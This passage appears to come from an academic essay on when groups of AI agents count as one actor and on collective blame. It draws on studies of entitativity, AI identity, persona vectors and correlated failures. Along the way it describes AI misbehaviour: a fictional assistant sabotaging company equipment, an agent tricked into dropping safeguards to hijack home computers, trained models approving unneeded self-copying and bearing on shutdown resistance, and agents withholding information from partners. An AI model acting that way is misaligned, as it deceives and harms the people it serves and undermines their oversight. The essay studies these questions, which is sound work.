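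In the summer camp study, support for punishing the group was 0.58 points higher when its members were friends, but even for strangers it was almost two points higher than support for punishing the innocent teenager. Much of the willingness to punish the group therefore had little to do with unity. Perhaps participants felt that somebody had to be punished for the windows, and nobody knew which two had broken them. An investigator who finds that one of seventeen Claudes authorised a bad routing, but can't find out which, would be tempted to punish the group for the same reason. Better records of which agent did what might then do more to protect the innocent than correcting people's impressions of unity.

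### What observers infer about the others

A common reason for blaming bystanders is that they could have stopped the culprit. In a study published in 2003, Lickel, Toni Schmader and David Hamilton examined whom the public held responsible, besides the killers, after two students shot and killed people at Columbine High School in Colorado. According to a summary by Effron and colleagues, the more people saw the killers' friends as a unit, the more responsible they held those friends, who had no direct part in the shooting. They inferred that the friends had failed to prevent the killings and had also encouraged them.

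Effron and colleagues tested the same inferences in an experiment in which 635 Americans read an article about either Holiday Inn or Airbnb. One version called the proprietors a "tightly knit team" who share information and follow strict rules, and compared them to a school of identical fish. The other said they rarely communicate, and compared them to fish of many species that each choose their own path. Participants then considered five misdeeds that a proprietor might commit, such as posting fake reviews or ignoring a law on smoke alarms. Blame for the company's senior managers averaged 3.30 out of 5 after the first version and 2.88 after the second.

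In Effron and colleagues' statistical model, the belief that managers had let the misdeed happen accounted for 0.38 of this 0.42 difference, and the belief that they had encouraged it accounted for only 0.03. The survey about Uber showed a similar pattern. The gap between the two beliefs may come partly from the wording of the questions, since someone who says that managers "should have prevented" a misdeed is already close to blaming them.

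These readers may have been reasoning well. The article about the close team told them that the parent company sets strict rules and that a central algorithm coordinates prices. A company with that much control probably could have done more about smoke alarms. Inferring that a group failed to prevent harm is sensible when the evidence shows control, and much less so when it shows only that the members wear matching sweaters. The same test applies to AI agents. An orchestrator that reads its subagents' output has some chance to catch a bad result, but a copy of the same model in a stranger's conversation has no such chance.

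Observers also infer that the members share a bad character. *How group and perceiver characteristics affect collective blame* reports two experiments on misconduct at work in which participants blamed co-workers more when they saw them as a single entity. They did so partly because they thought the co-workers had indirectly caused the misdeed, and partly because they thought everyone in the group shared the traits that led to it. People can infer shared traits even when the members have little contact. Uhlmann and colleagues, as described in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), found that people held a criminal's biological relatives responsible for the crime.

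Blaming someone for a cousin's robbery is unfair, but inferring a shared character is more justified with copies of an AI model. Two instances with the same weights start with the same dispositions, although their instructions may bring out different personas. If one instance uses default credentials to break into a network, it is reasonable to inspect the other to see whether it would do the same, but their similarity does not make the other responsible for the break-in.

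Seeing a group as a unit may also draw attention away from the member who did wrong. Pereira and van Prooijen cite evidence that the more entitative a group seems, the more mind people attribute to the group and the less they attribute to each member. They suggest that support for punishing the culprit might fall as support for punishing the group rises, but they did not test this. If they are right, treating a swarm of AI agents as one actor would make it easier to overlook the single agent or instruction that caused the trouble.

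### Influences that have nothing to do with the group

Observers' own attitudes affect these judgements. Adelman, Yogeeswaran and Lickel, in *They're All the Same, Sometimes*, found that prejudice towards Muslims influenced how unified people judged Muslims to be, and how responsible they held them for what one individual did. Someone who already wants to blame a group has a motive to see it as one thing, so a high rating of unity partly reflects the rater's attitudes. Disliking AI companies, or owning shares in them, presumably also affects how unified people judge AI agents to be.

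The way someone describes a group also affects whom people blame. *Where the Blame Lies* reports five preregistered experiments (with hypotheses and methods published before data collection) involving 3,335 adults and three conflicts between groups, including the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. When a description divided one side into its subgroups, readers were more likely to think that side was more to blame.

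This finding fits poorly with a simple theory that people blame a group more the more it looks like one thing, because the description drew attention to the group's parts. The results do not contradict each other, since these experiments concerned blame for a whole conflict rather than for one member's misdeed. But if a company listed the three hundred subagents involved in an incident, that might not reduce the blame and might even increase it.

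People can also unlearn collective blame to some extent. *Interventions highlighting hypocrisy* found that pointing out the inconsistency of blaming Muslims collectively for individual acts of violence reduced this blame. Such an appeal changes the observer and would have no effect on what connects the group's members.

### From one AI assistant to all of them

Manoli and colleagues asked whether one AI's misconduct changes how people see other AIs. They call it moral spillover when a moral attitude towards one individual carries over to others. In two preregistered experiments, Americans read a short story about an assistant at work and then answered questions about it.

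In the story, the assistant does calculations, solves problems and looks up information for a department with an important deadline. In the immoral version, it downloads malicious software onto the company's equipment so that the damage will excuse its delays. Its co-workers' work suffers, and many of them are scolded. In the neutral version, it downloads specialised software by the standard procedure, and nothing much happens. Half the participants read that the assistant was human, and half that it was a chatbot.

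Participants then rated both the individual assistant and its group on scales from 1 to 7. Manoli and colleagues measured negative moral agency by asking how likely the assistant was to do wrong, for example by breaking the law against an authority's orders. They measured positive moral agency by asking how likely it was to do good, for example by saving someone at risk to itself. A third scale measured moral patiency, or how much something deserves moral concern.

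The first experiment had 720 participants. (Manoli and colleagues also give 727, but the four conditions add up to 720 and the statistical tests match that number.) The group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. After the immoral story, the negative agency of chatbot assistants in general rose from 2.74 to 3.93, and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. Moral concern fell by almost the same amount for each, from 3.82 to 3.45 for chatbots and from 5.89 to 5.53 for humans. The rise in negative agency was a little larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant, so this experiment found no double standard.

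For the second experiment, with 684 participants, Manoli and colleagues gave the assistant a name, Ezal, which people in a pilot study had placed about midway between human-like and AI-like. They widened the group to "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". They also had everyone rate both groups. The negative ratings now spread only from the AI:

| | After the neutral story | After the immoral story |
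|---|---|---|
| Negative agency of AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Negative agency of humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |
| Moral concern for AIs | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Moral concern for humans | 6.59 | 6.34 |

Manoli and colleagues found significant changes for AIs but not for humans. They conclude that people judge all AIs for the actions of one but do not judge all humans that way. The effect on other AIs persisted when the AI that acted had a name.

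Manoli and colleagues point out that they changed three things at once between the experiments, so we can't conclude that the name protected other humans. The widening of the group may well matter most, since a personal assistant's sabotage could be evidence about personal assistants but is very little evidence about eight billion people. The phrase "double standard" also needs some care, because although people changed their view of AIs more, even after the immoral story they thought AIs less likely to do wrong than humans (3.61 against 4.15).

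Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a more homogeneous group than humans, as they tend to do with any group they don't belong to. They did not test this explanation, and a simpler one might do. Suppose that someone's opinion of a kind of thing is an average over the $n$ cases they already know. A new case $x$ then moves the average $\mu$ by

$$\Delta\mu = \frac{x - \mu}{n + 1}$$

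The less someone knows about a group, the more a single case will change their view of it. Participants rated the immoral AI's negative agency at 5.17, which is 2.66 above the neutral rating for AIs in general, and their rating of AIs in general rose by 1.10. The formula gives $n \approx 1.4$, so participants changed their rating as if everything they knew about AIs came from one or two earlier examples. The same calculation for humans gives about 14, but the true figure could be far higher because the change for humans was too small to distinguish from zero.

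People don't form opinions by simple averaging, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But they show that unfamiliarity could produce the asymmetry even if nobody sees AIs as one entity, or as especially alike. Unfamiliarity would also explain the first experiment, since most people have known few personal assistants. If this is right, the effect should shrink as people get to know more AI systems. Only about a quarter of the participants in the first experiment used AI or robotic devices at work, a share that has probably grown since.

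Spillover also differs from collective blame. Participants rated how likely other AIs were to do wrong, not whether those AIs should answer for what Ezal did. Someone who gets sick from eating a wild mushroom will avoid the whole species without blaming the other mushrooms or thinking they are all one organism. The experiments show that people readily treat AIs as one kind. They can't show whether any group of AIs is one agent, because the assistants were fictional and participants learned nothing about how they were connected.

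Longoni and colleagues had earlier found a similar asymmetry for mistakes rather than misdeeds. According to Manoli and colleagues' summary, more than 3,000 people in 13 experiments read about errors in government welfare programmes. An AI's error lowered participants' opinion of other AIs with similar duties more than a human official's error lowered their opinion of other officials. Longoni and colleagues call this "algorithmic transference" and attribute it to people seeing algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are.

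Whether the participants were mistaken depends on facts about the systems. If two welfare offices use copies of one model, a flaw in the first office's copy is very likely present in the second, and people would be right to worry about both. If the offices bought unrelated systems, a failure in one is much weaker evidence about the other. *Lost in the crowd* notes that when a group is more entitative, people generalise more from a single member and do so with more confidence. That confidence would be a problem for anyone who has to tell copies of one model from unrelated systems.

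People sometimes look beyond an AI and blame the people or company behind it. The evidence, which Manoli and colleagues review, is mixed. In an experiment with 248 people, participants blamed a self-driving car for an accident more than they blamed a human driver. Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people stories in which a human, an AI or a corporation put others at risk, and when harm resulted, participants blamed the AI least. Stuart and Kneer think people look instead for a human who can bear the blame, such as the AI's creator. Other researchers have found that people blame a service robot less than the firm that uses it. So an observer may see a group of agents and the company behind them as one entity, and the company may be the part they blame.

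To find out how well people can recognise a single actor among AI agents, a researcher would have to vary appearance and connection separately. Some observers would see agents with the same name and style, and others would see agents that differ in both. Within each set, some of the agents would exchange messages and work to one plan, and the rest would have no contact. Suppose that the share of observers who call the agents one actor came out like this (the figures are invented):

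| | Working to one plan | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Same name and style | 80% | 70% |
| Different names and styles | 40% | 30% |

These observers respond more strongly to appearance than to the plan. Changing the names moves their answers by 40 percentage points, while removing the plan moves them by 10. They would wrongly merge unconnected copies about 70 per cent of the time, and wrongly split differently named agents that were working together about 60 per cent of the time.

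## Similarity, proximity and form applied to AI agents

An observer who takes two agents for one because they share a name is relying on a superficial similarity, but the agents may also be alike in a much deeper way. Two instances of one AI model run on identical weights, whereas even identical twins, who start with almost the same genes, end up with different brains. The instances are more alike in this respect than any two people have ever been, so if similarity is ever good evidence of unity, it should be in this case.

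Campbell wrote his criteria for people, who have faces, clothes and positions in a room. Anyone applying similarity, proximity and pregnance to AI agents has to decide what counts as being alike, being close or forming a pattern, and that decision often determines whether the agents count as one.

### Same genes, same roots

Pando is a grove of quaking aspens in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks that grow from a single root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, which suggests that Pando is thousands of trees, but by some estimates it is the largest single organism on Earth.

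Pando seems to be one organism because its trunks share both genes and roots, but a gardener could separate the two. A cutting planted in another state would have Pando's genes but no connection to its roots. A branch from an unrelated aspen, grafted onto one of the trunks, would draw on Pando's roots but have different genes. Most commercial apple trees are grafted this way, with branches of one variety on the roots of another.

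Copies of a model that serve different users are like cuttings from one plant grown in separate gardens, alike but unconnected. A Claude orchestrator with Qwen subagents is more like a grafted tree, which joins different plants into one. The analogy is limited because genes determine more about a plant than a model's weights determine about how an instance behaves. An aspen cutting grows into an aspen wherever it is planted, but a few words of instruction can make one instance of a model argue for a proposal and another argue against it.

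### Six candidates for "the same AI"

One has to say what two AIs are before asking how similar they are. Beckmann and Butlin review the candidates philosophers have proposed and add two of their own. An invented case shows how the candidates differ.

Lena starts a conversation with model A on a server in Texas. Partway through, the product switches her to model B on a server in New York. Later her conversation moves to a server in California, still with model B, and the model drifts out of its assistant persona into one that claims to be conscious. Meanwhile, Omar is talking to model B on the New York server, where the model has also taken on the persona that claims to be conscious. L1, L2 and L3 are the three stretches of Lena's conversation, and O is Omar's conversation.

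| Candidate | What counts as one AI | Grouping | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Everything that runs on the same weights | L1 / L2, L3, O | 2 |
| Physical instance | One piece of hardware running a model | L1 / L2, O / L3 | 3 |
| Virtual instance | One model in one conversation | L1 / L2, L3 / O | 3 |
| Thread | One conversation, whichever models take part | L1, L2, L3 / O | 2 |
| Instance-persona | One persona within a virtual instance | L1 / L2 / L3 / O | 4 |
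| Model-persona | One persona of one model, across conversations | L1 / L2 / L3, O | 3 |

No two candidates give the same grouping, even where the totals agree.

The argument for counting the model as the agent is that companies train, name and release it, and that its instances share it exactly. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects both the model and the hardware as the thing we talk to. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he objects that the model is abstract and unchanging, and that it behaves too differently across contexts for any single character to fit it.

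A physical instance has a location and can be unplugged. But counting agents by physical instance splits Lena's conversation with model B in two and groups the first half with Omar's, although the two users are strangers and neither conversation affects the other.

The virtual instance keeps L2 and L3 together despite the change of server. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's analogy to a shopping cart on Amazon's website, which also runs on machines around the world. Beckmann and Butlin add that when a conversation moves, the new server usually runs the model through the whole transcript again and rebuilds the internal results that the old server had stored. Because the weights are the same, the rebuilt results are almost identical to the originals.

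Chalmers prefers the thread, which treats Lena's whole conversation as one interlocutor, as she probably would. Beckmann and Butlin object that a change of model disrupts more than a change of server does. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme with it. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and the researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began that line. If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received the words but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and might have ended the line with "habit". An investigator who treated the thread as a single actor could end up looking for a shared intention behind the two halves of the line when there was none.

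### Persona vectors

Both of Beckmann and Butlin's own candidates depend on research into how models adopt characters. As a model processes a token, it turns it into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *persona vector* is a direction in that space that corresponds to a character trait. Chen and colleagues (2025) found such directions by comparing a model's internal activity when a prompt asked for a trait, such as sycophancy, with its activity when a prompt told it to suppress the trait. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken the trait by moving the point:

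$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state, $v$ is the persona vector, and $\alpha$ sets how far to push and in which direction.

One such push changes behaviour on many unrelated subjects, which would explain how narrow training can bring out a general "evil" persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe a model that researchers trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When asked afterwards whom it would invite to dinner, the model named Hitler. The training is very unlikely to have taught it about dinner guests, but it could have moved the model towards a persona that its weights could already produce.

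The variation among characters also seems fairly simple. Lu and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average internal state for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions out of more than 4,000 accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The number was eight for Qwen 3 32B and nineteen for Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which are close to the trained assistant, to roles like ghost and demon.

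Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on how a persona lasts through a conversation. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had drifted into a conscious-sounding persona they call Aura. They then shifted the stored internal states for the model's own past words about 15 per cent towards the assistant, without changing the text. Asked "who are you?" ten times in each condition, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original states and a "language model" with the altered ones. Internal states that don't appear in the transcript therefore carried the persona forward, at least partly.

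On the instance-persona view, L3 is a new individual because its values and habits differ from those of L2. Counting it as new makes behaviour easier to predict, but it also means that the new individual starts with access to everything its predecessor took in. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but we normally think of him as one man who changed.

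The model-persona view groups L3 with O because both come from the same character-producing machinery in model B. If Lena deletes her account, opens a new one and coaxes the model back into Aura, it seems natural to say that she has, to some extent, got the old Aura back. But L3 and O have no contact. If Lena credibly tells Aura that a minister has resigned and Omar credibly tells it that the minister has not, a single mind comprising L3 and O would believe both claims. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a person can also believe different things at different times, after different experiences.

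That reply may be enough for a theory of minds, but it doesn't help much with deciding what counts as one actor. Someone who learns that the minister resigned can drop her earlier belief and change her plans, whereas L3 and O can't correct each other. *This Is So Claude!* similarly objects that even if researchers have found an internal handle on sycophancy, they have not found the boundaries of a single AI mind. An overseer can use the handle to tell that two conversations have the same character, and so what to expect of each, but not whether they are working together.

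### "Same weights, therefore one agent"

People who treat every copy of a model as one agent rarely spell out their reasoning. A full version would have four premises:

1. The instances have the same weights.
2. Instances with the same weights have the same dispositions.
3. Instances with the same dispositions have the same goals.
4. Instances with the same goals are one agent.

An outside observer can't easily tell whether two instances have the same weights. A product may switch between models under a single name, and a company may run a compressed version for some users. Even if the weights match, the instances may not be exact copies. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines exact copies as instances with the same base model, quantisation (rounding the weights so they take less computing power to run), surrounding software and instructions. By that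 standard, any two of the seventeen Claudes in the home-network story are not exact copies if they have different jobs.

The second premise is true in one sense and false in another. A model's weights $\theta$ fix the probability of each output $y$ given an input $x$, written $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Two instances with the same $\theta$ would respond to the same $x$ in the same way, apart from chance. But two agents at work almost never have the same $x$. In debate, a method researchers have proposed for checking AI answers, two instances of one model argue opposite sides before a judge, and each does well only if the other does badly. The judge may be a third instance of the same model.

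One line of text is enough to assign opposed roles. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), researchers had five commercial models each play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Apart from the rules, each agent got one line about its character: "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The weights also do not settle what a model prefers. Gilg and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin discuss, found an internal direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, it was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. In the evil persona, the same direction was strongly active for phishing.

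Requiring the same persona as well as the same weights would make the premise more plausible, but two instances with the same dispositions can still have conflicting goals. Arbel and colleagues point out that many goals are *indexical*, meaning that they refer to whoever has them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. If every copy of a model wants to help its own user, the copies share a goal in one sense, but they will be at odds whenever their users are.

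Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put copies in that position. The company asked 69 employees what they would like to buy and sell, gave each a 100-dollar budget, and let Claude agents trade on their behalf without consulting them. In the run that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals for real goods. One employee, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy. In one all-Opus run, a colleague's agent asked 75 dollars for a ten-year-old folding bike, Rowan's agent offered 55, and they settled on 65.

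The agents were made from the same weights, but they wanted different prices because each was trying to do well for its user. The conflict was mild, since Anthropic didn't make the market especially adversarial and both sides can gain from a sale. If Rowan later complained about the bike, anyone who treated the two agents as one actor would have to say that the same party was on both sides of the sale.

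The last premise fails too, because sharing a goal does not make agents one agent, even when the goal isn't indexical. Two agents that both want a program to pass its tests, but don't know about each other, may rewrite the same file and undo each other's work. A single agent making both sets of changes would normally make them in order. Similarly, two people who want the same bill to pass are not one lobbyist until something coordinates them, so formal tests of shared goals have to include coordination as well.

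Training can also give models with different weights a common aim. A developer could have Claude and GPT take turns writing the next step of a proof, and reward both only if the finished proof is correct. Each would then learn to help the other finish. Sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for agents to be one actor.

### What copies might share in every context

A better defence of the idea presents it as possible rather than proven. On this view, training leaves a model with dispositions that appear whatever role an instance is playing, and some of these may be goals for the world at large. The two debaters, or the two traders, would then differ only superficially. Each would do its assigned job until it had a chance to pursue a shared goal that took priority for both.

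There is evidence that agents running on the same model share dispositions. In Project Deal, some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but those instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for those employees' higher initial asking prices. The choice of model did affect prices. For the same item, Opus got 2.68 dollars more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 when selling and paid 2.45 dollars less when buying. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) similarly found that the company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Beckmann and Butlin note that if developers trained a model so thoroughly that it could adopt only one persona, the model-persona view would amount to counting one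 mind per model.

These results are about bargaining skill and habits of cooperation, neither of which is a goal that copies could pursue together. Copies can share traits because they were trained the same way, without working toward a common goal, just as graduates of a strict military academy may all stand up straight.

Copies might also coordinate without exchanging a message, simply because each expects the others to reason as it does. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Let $b$ be the chance, as one player sees it, that the other would change its choice in the same way. If both are set to cooperate, a player who switches to defecting can expect

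$$b \cdot 1 + (1-b)\cdot 3 = 3 - 2b$$

This is less than 2 whenever $b$ is above one half, so players who believe they are similar enough will cooperate out of self-interest. Causal decision theorists object that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models by telling them how similar they were to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent, with ten trials for each decision. When they did not mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of trials, and went back to defecting at higher levels.

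The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and hardly ever about the good of both players, so this cooperation can arise between agents with separate goals. It can also arise without any evidence of similarity, since Gemini and Claude cooperated more when the similarity scores were high, even when they were told that the scores came from dice rolls or coin tosses.

This mechanism also becomes less reliable in large groups. Kundu and colleagues prove that if $n$ players settle into a stable pattern of this kind, each falls short of the best common strategy by at most a fraction $1 - b^{\,n-1}$ of the range of possible payoffs. At 95 per cent similarity, this limit is 5 per cent for two players and 37 per cent for ten. For three hundred it is practically 100 per cent, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a large swarm.

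Copies would have a stronger reason to act together if each regarded the others as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, told five open models that another deployment existed with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked each whether that deployment was itself. Fewer than 1 per cent of the answers were yes. Hao and Ho then trained separate versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, after removing anything that expressed a preference or intention.

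| What the model learned that it is | Answers saying that the identical deployment "is me" |
|---|---|
| Its weights | 70% |
| Its goal | 80% |
| Its preferences | 83% |
| Its family of models | 39% |
| This running instance | 0% |

The two deployments were identical in every row, so the differences must come from what the models had learned about themselves. The family figure is low partly because those versions tended to call both deployments parts of one self, which Hao and Ho counted as a "no" answer. The training also affected the models' choices. Models that had learned to identify with their weights approved making an unneeded copy of themselves 53 per cent of the time, up from 15 per cent before the training, though they also became more willing to copy an unrelated system. They were also more willing to let an identical deployment take over from them, which is relevant to whose shutdown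 a model would resist.

These were answers to hypothetical questions, and no copies worked together. Still, the results support a limited version of the defence. Identical weights alone did not lead models to treat a copy as part of themselves, but a modest amount of training did, and a developer could cause this unintentionally. If one agent misbehaves, a shared model is still a good reason to inspect both, since they may make the same mistakes, but treating them as one actor would require evidence about their goals and whether they are coordinating.

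### Proximity as access

Robots have positions, so a researcher can apply Campbell's spatial criteria to them more or less directly. In *The Socially Invisible Robot* (2018), participants watched pairs of videos, each showing three simulated robots, and saw the robots that moved at the same speed on similar paths as highly entitative. Software agents have no visible position, and the distance between their servers is little help in judging whether they count as one, because conversations and hardware rarely match one to one.

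Distance matters between people because those who stand close together can hear each other, see what the others are doing and pass things across. For software, the nearest equivalent is access, meaning what one agent can read or change that another has produced. Access comes in degrees. When a model is asked to check its code at the end of the conversation where it wrote the code, it can draw on the internal results it stored while writing. A new instance given the code under fresh instructions shares only the text with the first, so it cannot use any plan that the first instance formed but did not write down. Agents with separate contexts may still share a memory, a folder or a message channel.

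It also matters how many others have the same access. Two agents that can both read a popular website are no closer than two people who live in the same country. A simple score would give more weight to places that few agents can read:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_{s} \frac{1}{n_s - 1}$$

The sum runs over every store $s$ that agents $i$ and $j$ can both read, and $n_s$ is the number of agents that can read it. Two agents that share a folder no one else can read score 1. Two agents that share a notebook with nine others score 0.1, and a site open to a million agents adds almost nothing. The formula leaves out direction, although access, unlike physical distance, often isn't the same both ways. In Anthropic's Research system, for example, the lead agent received every subagent's findings, but the subagents could not coordinate with one another.

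Proximity in this sense still resembles Campbell's criterion in some respects. An overseer can read it off a list of permissions at a single moment, just as one can see in a photograph who is standing near whom, and it matters for much the same reason. But it can turn into internal diffusion, Campbell's further criterion that whatever reaches one part spreads to the rest. If an overseer counts agents as close because they send each other messages, and then cites the messages as separate evidence of unity, the overseer has counted the same fact twice. It is safer to use proximity only for what agents *could* exchange, and diffusion for what actually passes between them and has an effect.

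Agents with access to one another do not always use it, so their permissions alone can make them look like a closer team than they are. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private thoughts of agents that had a cooperative objective and found that some models did badly because they chose to withhold things from the others. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times.

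### What an organisation chart can hide

An orchestrator and its subagents have very good form in Campbell's sense. A diagram of them looks like a small company's organization chart, with one box at the top and lines running down to the rest. Many products show users something similar, listing the agents and each one's job. The pattern is real, but it usually reflects which agent called which, or what the designer intended, and doesn't necessarily show whom each agent is working for.

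In the home-network story, for example, a chart of that Saturday's work would show Claude at the top, with its copies, the GPT-7 service and the Qwen agents below it. Arbel and colleagues then suppose that the real culprit was a stranger who had tricked one instance of GPT-7 into dropping its safeguards and told it to take over home computers through services that claim to speed up networks. In this version, GPT-7 started fifteen Qwens to help, and they set a trap for an innocent Claude.

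| Agent | Developer | Place on the household's chart | Working for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and its copies | Anthropic | Top, and the row below | The homeowner |
| GPT-7 | OpenAI | Adviser to Claude | The stranger |
| Qwen agents | A Chinese company | Helpers at the bottom | The stranger, through GPT-7 |
| Alexa | Amazon | Coordinator | The homeowner |

Someone who relied on the chart would make a merging error and treat all the agents as the homeowner's system, with Claude in charge of the agents that deceived it. Pregnance misleads here because the chart has the same shape whoever the principals are. To find the boundary that matters, an investigator would have to ask who started each agent and whose instructions it was following.

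It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count a coordinated group as separate agents. Five agents might have different names, run on models from five companies, and never exchange a message. Each opens the same text file every few minutes, reads the last line, does the next piece of work and adds a line of its own. A chart of calls between agents would show five unconnected dots. But if someone changed the last line to "start again from row 1", whichever agent read it next would go back to the beginning, and the others would carry on from there. The group has no visible form and no shared weights, yet it works through its task about as steadily as a single agent would. An overseer who knew about the file could detect the group by proximity.

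Similarity, proximity and pregnance can all agree and still suggest too much unity. In the run of Project Deal that counted, all 69 agents ran on one model. They posted in one shared channel, which cycled through them in random order, so the market also had a visible structure. On all three criteria they looked much more like a single group than the friends in the station hall did, but they were bargaining for 69 different people. The agreement between the criteria was weak evidence because Anthropic had chosen the model, set up the channel and arranged the turns, so the similarity, proximity and form were not independent of one another. The same will be true of most systems that one company builds.

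## When a shared fate is evidence of a single agent and when it is not

If three hundred AI agents stop work in the same second, they may have agreed to stop, or they may have lost access to the same server. Both cases satisfy Campbell's criterion of common fate. Agents that run on one company's model and use the same tools can fail or succeed together for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with acting as one.

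People who see others move together usually infer a reason. *Birds of a feather and birds flocking together* (Ip, Chiu and Wan, 2006) reports five experiments in which people who saw a group make the same movement invariably inferred a common goal. In *Collective directional movement and the perception of social cohesion*, Wilson and Mansour (2020) found that a pair who ran together over hills seemed closer than a pair who ran side by side on treadmills (5.80 against 4.82 out of 7). In another of their studies, participants imagined groups on a journey or at an event, and ratings of a group's common fate predicted its perceived cohesion better than ratings of its shared goals did. Wilson and Mansour add that mass transit has made such inferences less reliable, because people now regularly travel with strangers.

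### Four ways to share a fate

At least four different things can give a set of agents a common fate:

- *Common cause*: one thing affects all of them. A faulty update reaches every agent, or they all rely on a search tool that has started to return old pages.
- *Imposed common treatment*: somebody does the same thing to all of them, as when a company shuts down every copy of a model because one copy misbehaved.
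- *Interdependence*: what happens to one agent changes what happens to another. If one subagent collects data and another analyses it, a mistake by the collector will spoil the analysis.
- *Joint action*: the agents coordinate to reach a goal they share.

| | Do their outcomes move together? | Do the agents influence one another? | Bearing on whether they are one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Yes | Not necessarily | None by itself |
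| Imposed common treatment | Yes | Not necessarily | None by itself |
| Interdependence | Sometimes | Yes | Indirect |
| Joint action | Often | Usually | Direct |

Campbell's criterion detects only what is in the first column. Dee and Eli, the strangers in the station hall, met it because of a common cause, the departures board they both followed. The criterion can also miss interdependence. Two agents trying to buy the last seat on a flight affect each other a great deal, but one succeeds exactly when the other fails. Interdependence matters to agency because it gives agents a reason to take one another into account, though rivals have that reason too.

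The shared-fate criterion can become circular when outsiders impose the fate. Pereira and van Prooijen found that people are more willing to punish a whole group when it looks like a unit. Once everyone in the group is punished, the members do share a fate, and a later observer could cite that as evidence that they were already a unit. An overseer who suspends seventeen Claudes together should not count the suspension as evidence that they acted together.

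### A correlation without contact

A worked example shows how strong a link a common cause can produce. Suppose that on any given day there is a probability of 0.2 that a faulty update reaches all of a company's agents. On those days each agent fails with probability 0.9, and on other days with probability 0.1. Given the kind of day, the agents fail independently. The overall failure rate of an agent is

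$$P(F) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

and the probability that two particular agents both fail is

$$P(F_1, F_2) = 0.2 \times 0.9^2 + 0.8 \times 0.1^2 = 0.17$$

Two unconnected agents with the same failure rate would both fail only about 7 per cent of the time, since $0.26^2 \approx 0.07$. The correlation between the failures, which is 0 for unrelated events and 1 for events that always occur together, is

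$$\rho = \frac{0.17 - 0.26^2}{0.26 \times 0.74} \approx 0.53$$

If one agent fails, the probability that the other failed on the same day therefore rises from 26 to 65 per cent. The effect is larger in bigger groups. Ten of these agents would all fail on the same day about one day in fourteen, whereas ten unconnected agents with the same failure rate would do so about once in two thousand years.

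But the correlation disappears once we know about the update. On faulty days, two agents both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and on other days with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Within either kind of day, one agent's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The agents never influenced one another, and the correlation came entirely from combining the two kinds of day. A real overseer may not know there was an update, and can check only for the common causes they think of.

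### How often language models fail together

Researchers have measured this kind of correlation in real models, usually under the name *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing the idea. They showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off if everyone uses it, because their mistakes then happen together.

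Copies of one model fail together more often than different models do. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave four small open models questions with one true and one false answer. Errors in separate runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, against 0.40 for runs of different models. They convert a correlation into the number of independent forecasters that $N$ agents are worth:

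$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents with the cross-model correlation to about 2.2. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. When Begin and colleagues had 5 to 40 copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade in a simulated prediction market, the market was right 66 to 70 per cent of the time, no better than one copy.

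They traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation between runs from 0.56 to 0.80. The common cause in this case was the training, which happened before any of the agents started work.

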